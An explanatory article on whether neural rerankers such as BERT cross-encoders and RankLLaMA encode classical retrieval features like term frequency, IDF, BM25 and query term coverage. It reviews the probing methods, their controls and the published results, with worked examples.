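# Which retrieval features neural ranking models encode

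## Neural rankers and the classical features they are compared with

Information retrieval systems, such as search engines, score each document in a collection against a query and list the documents from the highest score to the lowest. For decades, the score came from a formula over word statistics, such as how often the query's words occur in a document and how rare those words are in the collection. Researchers designed these statistics, called features, by hand. The most accurate rankers today are neural networks, which learn to score documents from examples of queries with relevant and non-relevant documents. That training does not specify word counts or word rarity, so experiments are needed to find out whether the networks compute such features anyway, and which ones. The answer depends on how the networks compute a score and what exactly the classical features measure.

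### The pipeline and the rankers

Running a large network on every document in a collection takes too much computation, so most systems work in two stages. A fast method retrieves a short list, and a slower, more accurate model, called a reranker, reorders it. In the code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the classical formula BM25 fetches 100 candidates and a neural reranker keeps the best ten. The system in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), which answers questions from UK clinical guidelines, also uses a neural model in the first stage, but still applies the reranker only to the top results because of the computation it requires. When BM25 does the retrieving, every passage that reaches the reranker already shares at least one word with the query, so the reranker has to distinguish between candidates that all match to some degree.

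Rankers differ mainly in the point at which query and document come together. A cross-encoder takes both in a single input and outputs one relevance score. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives, the score is

$$s(q,d) = W \cdot h_{\text{CLS}}(q,d) + b$$

where $h_{\text{CLS}}$ is the vector that the network computes at a special position at the front of the input, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. Every word of the query can interact with every word of the document inside the network. That makes cross-encoders accurate, and also expensive, since each new query needs a full run of the network for each candidate.

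A dual encoder, also called a bi-encoder or dense retriever, encodes the query and the document separately, producing one vector for each, and scores the pair by the dot product or cosine of the two vectors. The document vectors do not depend on the query, so a system can compute them in advance. *Matryoshka Re-Ranker* (2025) gives this independence as the reason dual encoders suit the first stage of retrieval. However, the encoder has to compress the whole document into one vector without using the query.

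Late-interaction models sit between the two. They keep a vector for each sub-word token of the text (*Reproducing NevIR*, 2025), while a dual encoder keeps one vector for the whole text. ColBERT, the best-known late-interaction model, finds the most similar document token for each query token and adds up these similarities, so one can see which document word each query word matched. For this reason, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues count ColBERT among the "more explainable" architectures in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026).

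The newest rerankers start from large language models, which *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) defines as models with over one billion parameters that were first trained to generate text. Some systems prompt such a model with a query and a list of candidates and ask for the most relevant ones. Others fine-tune it to output a score. RankLLaMA, from *Fine-Tuning LLaMA for Multi-Stage Text Retrieval* (2023), is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to score one query-document pair at a time, and it is now the model usually studied in work on what LLM rerankers encode. It was fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them.

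Training teaches a neural ranker to score relevant passages above non-relevant ones. Many of the non-relevant passages are hard negatives, which resemble relevant passages, often because BM25 retrieved them and they share words with the query. Word matching alone separates the two poorly, so training on hard negatives favours networks that do more than match words, though they can still match words as well.

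### The parts of a transformer

All of these neural models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The starting vectors come from an embedding matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and a stack of layers then updates them. The cross-encoders that Vast and colleagues examine have 12 or 24 layers and between 33 and 340 million parameters. RankLLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A network's activations are the values it computes at a given layer for a given input.

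Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between token positions. A layer contains several attention heads, and for every token $j$ each head computes a set of weights over the tokens $i$ of the input:

$$a_{ji} = \text{softmax}_i\left(\frac{(W_Q x_j)^\top (W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the token vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d_h$ is the size of the head's vectors. The head uses the weights, which are positive and sum to one, to average the vectors $W_V x_i$, where $W_V$ is a third learned matrix, and passes the result to position $j$. (The Q stands for "query", but this is unrelated to the search query, since every token has one, including the document's tokens.) A head with large weights between a query word and the same word in the passage may well be matching words, which is why several studies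 start from attention patterns.

The feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector independently of the other positions. In *Probing Ranking LLMs*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2025) say that the MLPs contain about two thirds of the parameters, and they look for classical features in the activations immediately after each MLP.

Both steps add their output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. This running total is usually called the residual stream. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) describes it as a common channel through which earlier components pass information to later ones. Researchers can sometimes trace one of these transfers from one component to another, and the more ambitious interpretability methods rely on this.

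Each model computes its score at a single token position. BERT, the 2018 Google model behind many cross-encoders, uses [CLS], a token at the front of the input that corresponds to no word. Any token in BERT can attend to any other, so [CLS] can collect information from the whole query-document pair. RankLLaMA is a decoder-only model, in which a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so its score comes from the end-of-sequence token. RankLLaMA's input also puts the query before the document, so a matching mechanism can carry information only from the query's tokens to the document's, whereas in BERT it can run in both directions.

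### The classical features

Term frequency, or TF, is the number of times that a term $t$ occurs in a document $d$, written $c(t,d)$. Inverse document frequency, or IDF, measures how rare the term is across a collection. If the collection has $N$ documents and $df(t)$ of them contain the term, then Qin, Liu and colleagues, in *LETOR*, a Microsoft benchmark for rankers that learn from hand-built features, compute

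$$\text{idf}(t) = \log \frac{N - df(t) + 0.5}{df(t) + 0.5}$$

A term in ten documents out of a million gets a large weight, and a term in exactly half of them gets zero. TF*IDF multiplies this weight, the inverse document frequency (IDF), by the term frequency (TF).

A neural reranker receives only one query and one passage. That is enough to count TF, but IDF depends on the whole collection. Any trace of IDF inside a reranker must therefore come from word statistics learned during training and stored in its weights.

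BM25 combines both with document length:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t) \cdot \frac{c(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{c(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

where $|d|$ is the document's length in words and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The parameter $k_1$ controls saturation. As the count grows, a term's contribution levels off towards $(k_1+1)$ times its IDF, so the tenth occurrence adds much less than the first. The parameter $b$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the formula discounts counts in long documents; at $b=0$ length has no effect. Common choices lie between 1.2 and 2 for $k_1$ and between 0.5 and 0.8 for $b$.

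*Supporting Interoperability Between Open-Source Search Engines with the Common Index File Format* (2020) points out that BM25 has many variants and parameter settings. Some variants omit the factor $(k_1+1)$, which changes every score but not the ranking. Other choices do change rankings. *BM25S* (2024) compares settings on BEIR, a benchmark of retrieval datasets from many domains. Moving from $k_1=1.2$, $b=0.75$ to $k_1=0.9$, $b=0.4$ raised the average score only from 39.9 to 41.1, but raised the score on one dataset from 50.3 to 63.8. So a finding that a network does or doesn't contain BM25 is about one version of the formula, with IDF values from one collection.

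The standard long list of such features comes from Microsoft (2010), which released the MSLR datasets for training rankers. The datasets cover more than 30,000 queries, and each pair of query and web page has a relevance label from 0 to 4 and 136 feature values. The list names most features without explaining them, but *Feature Selection and Model Comparison on Microsoft Learning-to-Rank Data Sets* (Lei and Han, 2018) explains what the names mean. The covered query term number is how many of the query's terms occur in the text, and the covered query term ratio is that number divided by the number of terms in the query. Both measure query term coverage. A stream is a part of a web page, such as its title or body, and stream length, written $L$, is the length of its text. The list repeats 25 kinds of feature over five streams, while a plain passage has only one stream.

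TF, TF/L (term frequency divided by stream length) and TF*IDF each appear in the list as a sum, a minimum, a maximum, a mean and a variance. These statistics are calculated over the query terms, not over all the words in the passage. The maximum of TF is therefore the count of the most frequent query term in the passage, even if a word outside the query, such as "the", occurs ten times as often. The minimum is zero if the passage lacks even one query term. Chowdhury and colleagues probe LLM rerankers for 19 features from the list: these fifteen, the two coverage measures, stream length and BM25.

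The 19 features fall roughly into lexical features (the fifteen statistics of TF, TF/L and TF*IDF), a document-structure feature (stream length) and query-document features, which describe the match as a whole (coverage and BM25). The groups overlap because the lexical statistics also need a query to determine which words to count. Qin and colleagues classify features by whether they depend on the query, the document or both. They add that a linear ranking function cannot use a query-only feature such as summed IDF, because its value is the same for every candidate.

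### A worked example

For the query "heron bird nest" and the ten-word passage "A heron guards its nest while another heron hunts nearby", the counts for the three query terms are 2, 0 and 1. Two of the three terms occur, so coverage is 2 and the coverage ratio is 0.67. If the IDFs are 5 for "heron", 1 for "bird" and 2 for "nest", the fifteen lexical features are as follows.

| Over the three query terms | TF | TF/L | TF*IDF |
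| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values | 2, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0, 0.1 | 10, 0, 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.67 | 0.0067 | 18.67 |

For BM25, let $k_1=1.2$, $b=0.75$ and the average length be ten words, so that the length correction equals 1. "Heron" contributes $5 \times (2 \times 2.2)/(2+1.2) = 6.875$, "nest" contributes $2 \times (1 \times 2.2)/(1+1.2) = 2$, and "bird" contributes nothing. The score is 8.875.

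The features respond differently to small changes in the passage. Replacing "nearby" with a third "heron" raises BM25 by 0.98, compared with 1.875 for the second "heron" and 5 for the first. Replacing "nearby" with "bird" instead raises BM25 by exactly 1 and also makes coverage complete. Adding ten words that are not in the query lowers BM25 to about 6.79 but leaves the sum of TF at 3. The original passage scores nothing for "bird" on any of these features, even though a heron is a bird, a connection that neural rankers can make.

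In each column, the sum is three times the mean because the query has three terms. The two would carry the same information if every query had three terms, but query lengths vary, so a linear model that predicts one well can fail on the other.

### Retrieval axioms

Good classical formulas have certain properties in common. Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, wrote these down as constraints that any reasonable ranking function should satisfy, and later work calls them retrieval axioms. Studies of neural rankers rely mostly on five:

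- TFC1: of two equally long documents, the one with more occurrences of the query term scores higher.
- TFC2: each further occurrence of the query term raises the score by less than the one before.
- TDC: of two equally long documents with the same total number of query-term occurrences, the one with more occurrences of the rarer term scores at least as high.
- LNC1: adding a word that is not in the query does not raise the score.
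- STMC1: if neither of two one-word documents contains the query word, the one closer to it in meaning scores higher.

Fang and Zhai (2006) later added STMC1 in *Semantic Term Matching in Axiomatic Approaches to Information Retrieval*. In their example, a document with the single word "vehicle" should rank above one with the single word "fish" for the query "car". BM25 gives both a score of zero. Fang and colleagues point out that TFC2 also implies a preference for coverage. If two documents are equally long and have the same number of matches, on terms of equal IDF, the one that covers more distinct terms should rank higher.

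The axioms are an imperfect measure of ranking quality. Fang and colleagues checked three classical formulas against their six constraints, and none satisfied all six unconditionally. BM25 in the form above violates TFC1 for any term that occurs in more than half of the documents, because the term's IDF is then negative and an extra match lowers the score. A formula that satisfies every axiom can also still rank documents poorly.

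### Datasets and the measure of quality

Most of the rankers whose internals researchers have examined were trained on MS MARCO, Microsoft's large collection of search questions and web passages. Its relevance labels are sparse, and many good passages have none. The TREC Deep Learning tracks, a series of evaluations, provide better labels for testing because assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, graded many passages per query on a scale from 0 to 3. Vast and colleagues use the 2019 to 2022 tracks, which contain 226 queries and more than 400,000 judgements.

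The TREC passages and questions test a ranker in-distribution because they resemble the training data. BEIR is the usual source of out-of-distribution data, which includes biomedical literature, financial questions and scientific papers. Neural rankers tend to do worse on BEIR than on MS MARCO, and Vast and colleagues note that the drop is smaller for cross-encoders than for dual encoders.

The standard measure of a ranking is NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. It divides the relevance grade at each position $i$ by $\log_2(i+1)$, so that lower positions count for less, then sums these values and divides the sum by the highest sum any ordering could reach. Three results with grades 3, 0 and 2 give $3 + 0 + 1 = 4$. The ideal order 3, 2, 0 gives 4.26, so NDCG is 0.94. NDCG@10 uses only the first ten results, and papers often multiply it by 100. On that scale, Chowdhury and colleagues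 report 50.6 for BM25 on the 2019 TREC queries and 75.6 for the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA; for 2020 the figures are 48.0 and 77.4. Given this gap, the network may be computing the classical statistics and adding to them, or it may be doing something else.

### Decodable, used, and visible in behaviour

The claim that a ranker "has" term frequency, or BM25, can mean several things, and different experiments test each.

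A feature is decodable if its value can be predicted from the model's activations. A probe is a small model trained to make that prediction. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the ranking score depends on it, a limitation that Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a network could encode passage length as a by-product of tracking word positions, with no effect on the ranking. A failed probe rules out only the kind of encoding that the probe could read. The network might not encode BM25 as a single number, but still encode its components in different places.

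A model uses a feature if changing its internal representation of that feature changes the score. Testing this requires an intervention, such as switching off an attention head or copying activations from a run on one passage into a run on another (activation patching). Lu and colleagues use interventions to trace a BM25-like computation through a small cross-encoder. Interventions give the strongest evidence about mechanism, but they are laborious. Vast and colleagues left activation patching and related methods out of their main comparison of three models over several datasets because they are hard to scale.

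A third kind of test uses only the model's scores. For example, a tester can add another "heron" to the passage and check whether the score goes up, as TFC1 requires. Anyone who can run the ranker can do this, even if its weights are secret. But the score could rise because the network counts matching words, because a larger share of the passage is now about herons, or because the passage as a whole has moved closer in meaning to the query. TFC1 holds in all of these cases, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

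## How a regression probe tests for a feature

A regression probe predicts a feature's value with a weighted sum of a ranker's activations. The researcher computes the feature's true values from the text, fits the weights on some query-passage pairs and tests them on others. Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2024) applied the method to four LLM rerankers in *Understanding Ranking LLMs*, an earlier version of *Probing Ranking LLMs*. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA and fine-tuned the other two rerankers in a similar way from Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B.

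### From text to labels and vectors

The probing dataset pairs each of 500 queries from MS MARCO's development set with 100 passages retrieved by BM25, for a total of 50,000 pairs. Each pair is labeled with the values of the 19 classical features and seven similarity scores, such as the cosine between the TF*IDF vectors of query and passage. The probes have to predict these labels.

IDF is usually computed over the whole collection, but Chowdhury and colleagues computed it separately for each query, from its 100 retrieved passages. BM25 retrieves passages because they contain the query's words, so a word that is rare on the web can be common among the 100. With the IDF formula given earlier, a term in 90 of the 100 passages gets a weight of $\log(10.5/90.5) = -2.15$, even if hardly any other passage in MS MARCO contains it. Labels based on this IDF measure rarity within the candidate list,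 while a ranker can only have learned rarity in its training text.

Next, they ran the pairs through each ranker and recorded every token's hidden state after each layer's MLP. A pair of 100 tokens produces 100 vectors per layer, which they averaged into a single vector of 4,096 numbers for the 7B model and 5,120 for the 13B model. Taking the maximum over tokens instead gave comparable scores, with minor exceptions.

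Averaging token vectors is itself a computation, so a probe trained on the average could find a feature that no single token's vector contains. For example, suppose a ranker set one dimension of each passage token's vector to 1 if the token matched a query word and to 0 otherwise. The average of that dimension would be the number of matches divided by the number of tokens, which is close to a length-normalised term frequency.

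Each feature has a balanced dataset of more than 5,000 pairs, with about as many low values as high ones. Without balancing, a probe can do well on most pairs by predicting the most common value. The data are split 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets, with five-fold cross-validation to limit overfitting. Each feature gets its own probe at each layer, so testing all 19 features across the 7B model's 32 layers requires 608 probes.

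### The regression and its penalty

Let $h_i$ be the averaged vector for pair $i$ at one layer, and $y_i$ the label. With an L1 penalty, the probe's weights $w$ and intercept $b$ are the values that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is the squared prediction error over the $n$ training pairs. The second penalizes large weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A dataset of 5,000 pairs leaves 3,000 for training, fewer than the 4,096 weights. A regression with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels exactly, including random ones, so some penalty is necessary.

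The L1 version, known as Lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero. Chowdhury and colleagues call the dimensions whose weights stay nonzero "context neurons". Ridge regression penalises $w_j^2$ instead, which shrinks the weights but almost never sets one to zero.

It is unclear whether they used ridge or Lasso regression. They describe their probes as ridge regressions, but in the next paragraph as Lasso with $\alpha = 0.1$. One result suggests Lasso, since they found 23% of the features in a single neuron, 32% in two or three, and 45% in four or more. Ridge would have given nearly every neuron some weight, so they would have needed a further selection step to get such counts. On the other hand, Caraeni and Fatima fitted ridge probes for about two dozen features on all 32 layers of RankLLaMA 7B in *Mechanistic Interpretability Probing Information Retrieval Ranking LLMs*, a student project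 that Allan sponsored, which is at most a hint that the group usually uses ridge.

The choice can change the results because Lasso depends on the units of the label. In the objective above, every weight is zero unless some dimension's covariance with the label exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose a TF/L feature has a standard deviation of 0.03 and each activation dimension has a standard deviation of 1. Their covariance cannot exceed 0.03, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the probe would predict the mean every time. The same penalty would hardly affect a probe for stream length, which varies by tens of words. A ridge probe's score stays the same when the label's units change. Standardising the labels first would solve the problem for Lasso, but Chowdhury and colleagues do not mention doing so.

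### Reading R²

The probe's score on held-out pairs is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean label. The fraction compares the probe's squared error with the error of always guessing the mean. Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the mean gives 0. Chowdhury and colleagues count a feature as strongly present if its R² exceeds 0.85 in any layer, and as missing if it stays at or below 0.1 in the final layer. A feature can fall into neither group.

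R² has no lower limit. If the labels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, their mean is 2.5 and the denominator is $2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5$. A probe that predicts 11, 12, 13 and 14 is off by 10 each time, so the numerator is $4 \times 10^2 = 400$ and $R^2 = 1 - 400/5 = -79$. The correlation between these predictions and the labels is still +1.

A negative R² means that the probe did worse on the held-out pairs than predicting the mean would have, perhaps because it overfitted the training pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues write that R² ranges from 0 to 1 and that a negative value "confirms a negative correlation" between the feature and the neuron's activations, but neither claim is correct. If a neuron's activation falls as the feature rises, the regression gives that neuron a negative weight. For example, an activation equal to minus the feature would, with a weight of −1 and no penalty, predict the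 feature perfectly and give an R² of 1. The negative scores in their results therefore come from failed probes and don't show the direction of any relationship.

If all the labels are the same, the denominator of R² is zero. In that case, according to the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, its *r2_score* function returns 1.0 by default if the predictions are perfect and 0.0 otherwise. This could matter for features such as the minimum of TF, which is zero whenever a passage lacks one of the query's terms. If every label in a test set were zero, a probe that always predicts zero would get a perfect score without using any information from the ranker. Balanced datasets should prevent this, provided that enough passages contain all the query terms.

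### Whether the ranker uses the feature

A high R² leaves several questions open, and each needs its own check. Chowdhury and colleagues ran one of these checks, testing whether the neurons they found affect the ranking. They report no random-label controls and no probes on base or untrained models, and they do not say whether they kept each query's passages in the same split.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use. This matters for RankLLaMA, which computes its score from the end-of-sequence token. In a 100-token input, the other 99 last-layer vectors have no effect on the score, but the probe's input is an average that includes them. So even a perfect R² in the last layer could come entirely from vectors that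 the ranker doesn't use.

Chowdhury and colleagues did run a check using Shapley values, which divide a result among its contributors according to how much each one adds in different combinations. They divided the change in NDCG among last-layer neurons. The neurons that the probes had linked to features with an R² above 0.85 ranked within the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 cases for the 7B model and 84 of 100 for the 13B model. This is good evidence that those neurons matter to the ranking, but weaker evidence that the features do, because one neuron can carry several kinds of information and the ranking may depend on information that nobody probed for.

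Amnesic probing tests the information more directly. For a probe with weight vector $w$, the researcher replaces each hidden state $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, and then runs the rest of the network. If $w$ predicts query term coverage and NDCG falls sharply, the ranker was probably using the removed information. Barez and colleagues point out that the opposite result is less informative, since a network may keep a second copy elsewhere. The removal can also damage other information that happens to lie in the same direction. They count a probe without such a causal test as a way to generate hypotheses, and do not regard it as mechanistic interpretability at all.

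### Whether fine-tuning put it there

Llama 2 was trained on a large amount of text before it was fine-tuned to rank passages, and it may already have encoded repeated words or text length. Fitting the same probes to the base model on the same pairs would test this. If coverage is as easy to decode from the base model, the high R² in RankLLaMA is evidence about language models in general and shows little about what ranking training adds.

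The available evidence on fine-tuning is indirect. In *How Relevance Emerges*, Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia models with LoRA and then removed the updates. NDCG fell from between 69 and 77 to between 15 and 19 on a 0-to-100 scale, so the base models rank badly. But LoRA of rank 1, in which the update to each weight matrix responds to a single direction of its input, was enough to reach an NDCG@10 of 73 to 75 on the 2019 TREC queries. A change that small seems more likely to reuse features that the model already computes than to build many new ones, although Nijasure and colleagues did not probe the base models for features. However, *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA does shift attention towards signals such as word rarity, in the same middle layers that produce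 most of RankLLaMA's gain.

A network with random weights is a stricter baseline. Its activations depend on the words in the input and the length of the text, so a probe may succeed even if the network has learned nothing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared an untrained network with ELMo, a language model from 2018, using linear probes that predict each word's part of speech. The probe got 96.3% right on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Without the untrained baseline, the 96.6% would look like evidence that ELMo had learned grammar from text.

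### Whether the probe learned it by itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task using any information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang measure this with control tasks. They assign each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, the same one everywhere the word occurs, and train the same type of probe to predict these tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

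| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probes perform about equally well on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer can also memorise almost all the random tags. This favours linear probes like those of Chowdhury and colleagues, though even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. Selectivity is also higher for ELMo's second layer (31.4) than for the untrained network (20.6), which means that probes on the trained layer rely less on word identity.

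A control probe scores at chance when there is nothing for it to memorise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests small networks on tasks such as parity. Its control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.5, while its real probes reached at least 0.9997.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks, using the example of a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. Selectivity would rank this probe as the worst of those compared, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The random tags depend only on word identity, which the representation contains, so the representation also contributes to a high control score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors. By this measure, a feature is better encoded if a simpler probe can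 extract it, and researchers don't need to tune the probe for selectivity.

### Keeping the passages of a query together

In ranking data, a probe can memorise the query most easily. If 5,000 pairs were spread evenly over the 500 queries, each query would have ten passages. With a random 60% of the pairs used for training, all but about one in 4,000 test passages would share a query with a training passage. A probe could then learn to recognise a query and predict its typical label.

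A probe can have a high R² even if it only predicts differences between queries. Suppose that two passages for a short query cover 2 and 3 of its terms, and two passages for a long query cover 7 and 8. A probe that predicts 2.5 for both short-query passages and 7.5 for both long-query passages has a total squared error of 1, compared with 26 for predicting the overall mean of 5 every time. Its R² is 0.96, but its predictions are the same for both passages of a query, and a ranking can only use differences between passages for the same query.

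Putting all of a query's passages into the same split prevents this kind of memorising. Hewitt and Liang similarly point out that a probe can beat chance on a control task only for words it saw in training. But a grouped split does not remove everything that a query's passages share. A probe can still read the length of an unseen query from its activations, and longer queries tend to have higher coverage numbers.

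Shuffling labels within a group deals with that as well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control probes train on real labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes beat them. For a ranker, the equivalent is to shuffle each feature's labels among the passages of one query. In the coverage example, a control probe trained this way could still score 0.96, which would show that the original probe's 0.96 came from the queries, not the passages.

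## Features that probes find in rankers

Researchers probed BERT-based rankers several years before they probed large language models. The first of these studies looked for general language skills, and a later one looked for BM25.

### Probes of BERT rankers

Fan, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Linguistic Study on Relevance Modeling in Information Retrieval*, fine-tuned BERT separately for three tasks: finding documents for short queries, finding passages that answer a question (MS MARCO), and choosing the next reply in a technical support chat. They froze each model and trained small classifiers on its layers for 16 language tasks, such as tagging parts of speech. For each language task, they compared the best layer of each fine-tuned model with that of the original BERT.

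None of the 16 tasks involves term counts, IDF or BM25. Synonym identification, in which the probe decides whether two different words from similar contexts mean the same thing, is the closest to a retrieval feature. Its score rose from about 66 to 78 after fine-tuning on documents, 76 after fine-tuning on answers and 81 after fine-tuning on chat replies. In all three cases, this was the largest gain of any task. The gains are consistent with STMC1, the axiom that a document sharing no words with the query should score higher when its words are closer in meaning to the query's.

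Most of the other changes are too small to interpret. For example, the score for named entity recognition (spotting names of people, places and organisations) rose from 80.1 to 80.95 after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. But the original BERT's score on this task varies between 80.1 and 83.5 across the three comparisons, even though the model is the same. The three baseline scores for synonyms differ by only 0.02, so the gain there is real.

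Fan and colleagues also trained BERT on some of these skills before fine-tuning it for retrieval. Synonym training raised the retrieval score from 45.9 to 46.3 for documents, from 36.7 to 37.0 for answers (not a significant change) and from 81.7 to 82.6 for replies. These gains are small compared with the jump in probe scores, perhaps because BERT already learns synonyms well from the retrieval data.

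Wallat, Beringer and colleagues (2023), in *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities*, tested directly whether BERT encodes BM25 scores. They fine-tuned BERT on MS MARCO, once for passages and once for documents, and sampled 60,000 query-passage pairs for the probes. They sorted the BM25 scores into ten bins and trained the probe to predict the bin. The probe had one hidden layer and learned which tokens to attend to, so it was considerably more flexible than a linear regression on averaged token representations.

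Probes estimated BM25 far more accurately from both rankers than from random embeddings. Probes on the original BERT were about as accurate as those on the rankers, so most of the information needed to estimate BM25 is already in BERT before any ranking training.

The passage ranker did stand out on a second measure, compression, which is based on minimum description length. To compute it, Wallat and colleagues trained the probe on a small part of the data, counted the bits it needed to encode the labels of the next part, added that part to the training data and repeated the process. A uniform guess over ten bins takes $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits per label, so if the probe averages 1.66 bits, the compression is 2. Compression is higher when the probe can learn from few examples, which means the information is easy to extract. It was markedly higher for the passage ranker than for the original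 BERT, which suggests that fine-tuning made BM25 information easier to extract even though it added little.

The other three probes gave mixed results. Fine-tuning slightly improved the compression of semantic similarity, measured as the cosine between the averaged word vectors of the query and passage. It also helped with coreference, such as linking "trump" in a query to "the former president" in a passage, but not with named entities.

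They then trained new rankers to predict BM25 bins and relevance at the same time. NDCG@10 on the 2019 TREC queries rose from 67.8 to 69.0 when they attached the BM25 task to layer 6, where BM25 had been easy to decode with probes, but fell to 65.9 when they attached it to layer 12. The largest gain came from training on named entities, the one skill that ranking training had not improved. This raised NDCG@10 on the 2020 queries from 67.4 to 70.5. Adding a feature can therefore help a ranker whether or not the ranker had encoded it by itself.

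### Four rankers and four features

Chowdhury and colleagues moved from BERT to rankers about 60 times as large and from ten bins to continuous values. They trained their own two rerankers, RankLlama3-8b and RankPythia-6.9b, for one pass over the data with LoRA of rank 32. All four models rank about equally well:

| Test set and measure | RankLlama2-7b | RankLlama2-13b | RankLlama3-8b | RankPythia-6.9b | BM25 |
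| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MS MARCO dev, MRR@10 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 16.7 |
| TREC 2019, NDCG@10 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 50.6 |
| TREC 2020, NDCG@10 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 72.4 | 71.5 | 48.0 |

MRR@10 is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, counting zero if the top ten contains none. Like NDCG here, it is multiplied by 100.

In RankLlama2-7b, four of the 19 classical features passed the threshold of $R^2 = 0.85$ in at least one layer:

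- covered query term number
- covered query term ratio
- the mean of TF/L over the query terms
- the variance of TF*IDF over the query terms

The summary in the paper's earlier version also lists the minimum of TF and the minimum of TF/L as prominent features. Both are zero unless the passage contains every query term, so they are closely related to coverage.

Coverage is the clearest case, with its two features reaching an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.98 in all four rankers. At 0.95, the probe's typical error is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ standard deviations. If the number of covered terms had a standard deviation of 1.5, the probe would typically be off by about a third of a term, so rounding its prediction would usually give the right count.

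If a ranker only marked the tokens that match a query word, a linear probe could not recover a count this accurate. It could read matches per token from the tokens' average, but could not multiply that by the length to get the number of matches. The marks would also count a repeated "heron" twice, whereas coverage counts it once. A ranker that encodes coverage must therefore do more, for example by keeping a running count of the distinct terms found so far. Alternatively, the probe may have predicted coverage by identifying the query, since passages that BM25 ranks highly for the same query tend to cover similar numbers of its terms. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report $R^2$ within single queries, which would show which explanation is right.

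Mean TF/L should be easier to find, since averages of match marks approximate it. But the same reasoning predicts a high score for the sum of TF/L, and the probes found almost no trace of it. The success with the mean also suggests that Lasso's trouble with labels that have small values did not affect these probes, either because some activation dimensions vary widely or because Chowdhury and colleagues rescaled the labels or used ridge regression.

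The variance of TF*IDF is large when one query term dominates the match, as "heron" does in the worked example. If all the IDFs doubled, the variance would quadruple. The IDFs are the same for every candidate document for a query, so much of this feature's variation may be between queries, and that variation cannot affect how a query's candidates are ranked.

### Agreement between the rankers

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the highest $R^2$ of each feature across the four models and found broadly the same profile. The models differed most on the maximum of TF and the variances of TF and TF*IDF, one of which is among the four strongly encoded features. RankPythia tended to peak somewhat higher on these three.

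They conclude that their findings generalise beyond a single LLM. The agreement between Llama 2 and Pythia makes it unlikely that encoding coverage is peculiar to Llama 2, because Pythia comes from a different organisation and was trained on different text. But all four rankers were fine-tuned on MS MARCO and probed on the same kind of pairs, so any weakness in the probing data would affect them all in the same way. The rankers would probably also agree if every large language model encoded repeated words before any ranking training, as the original BERT apparently does for BM25.

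### Where in the network the features appear

In RankLlama2-7b, the $R^2$ of the four features increases from the first layer towards the last. In BERT, by contrast, Wallat and colleagues found that BM25 became easier to decode up to layer 5 or 6 of 12, then slowly harder until layer 11, and much harder in layer 12. Semantic similarity was easiest to decode in layer 4. They suggest that later layers give priority to other information, possibly built from these simpler signals.

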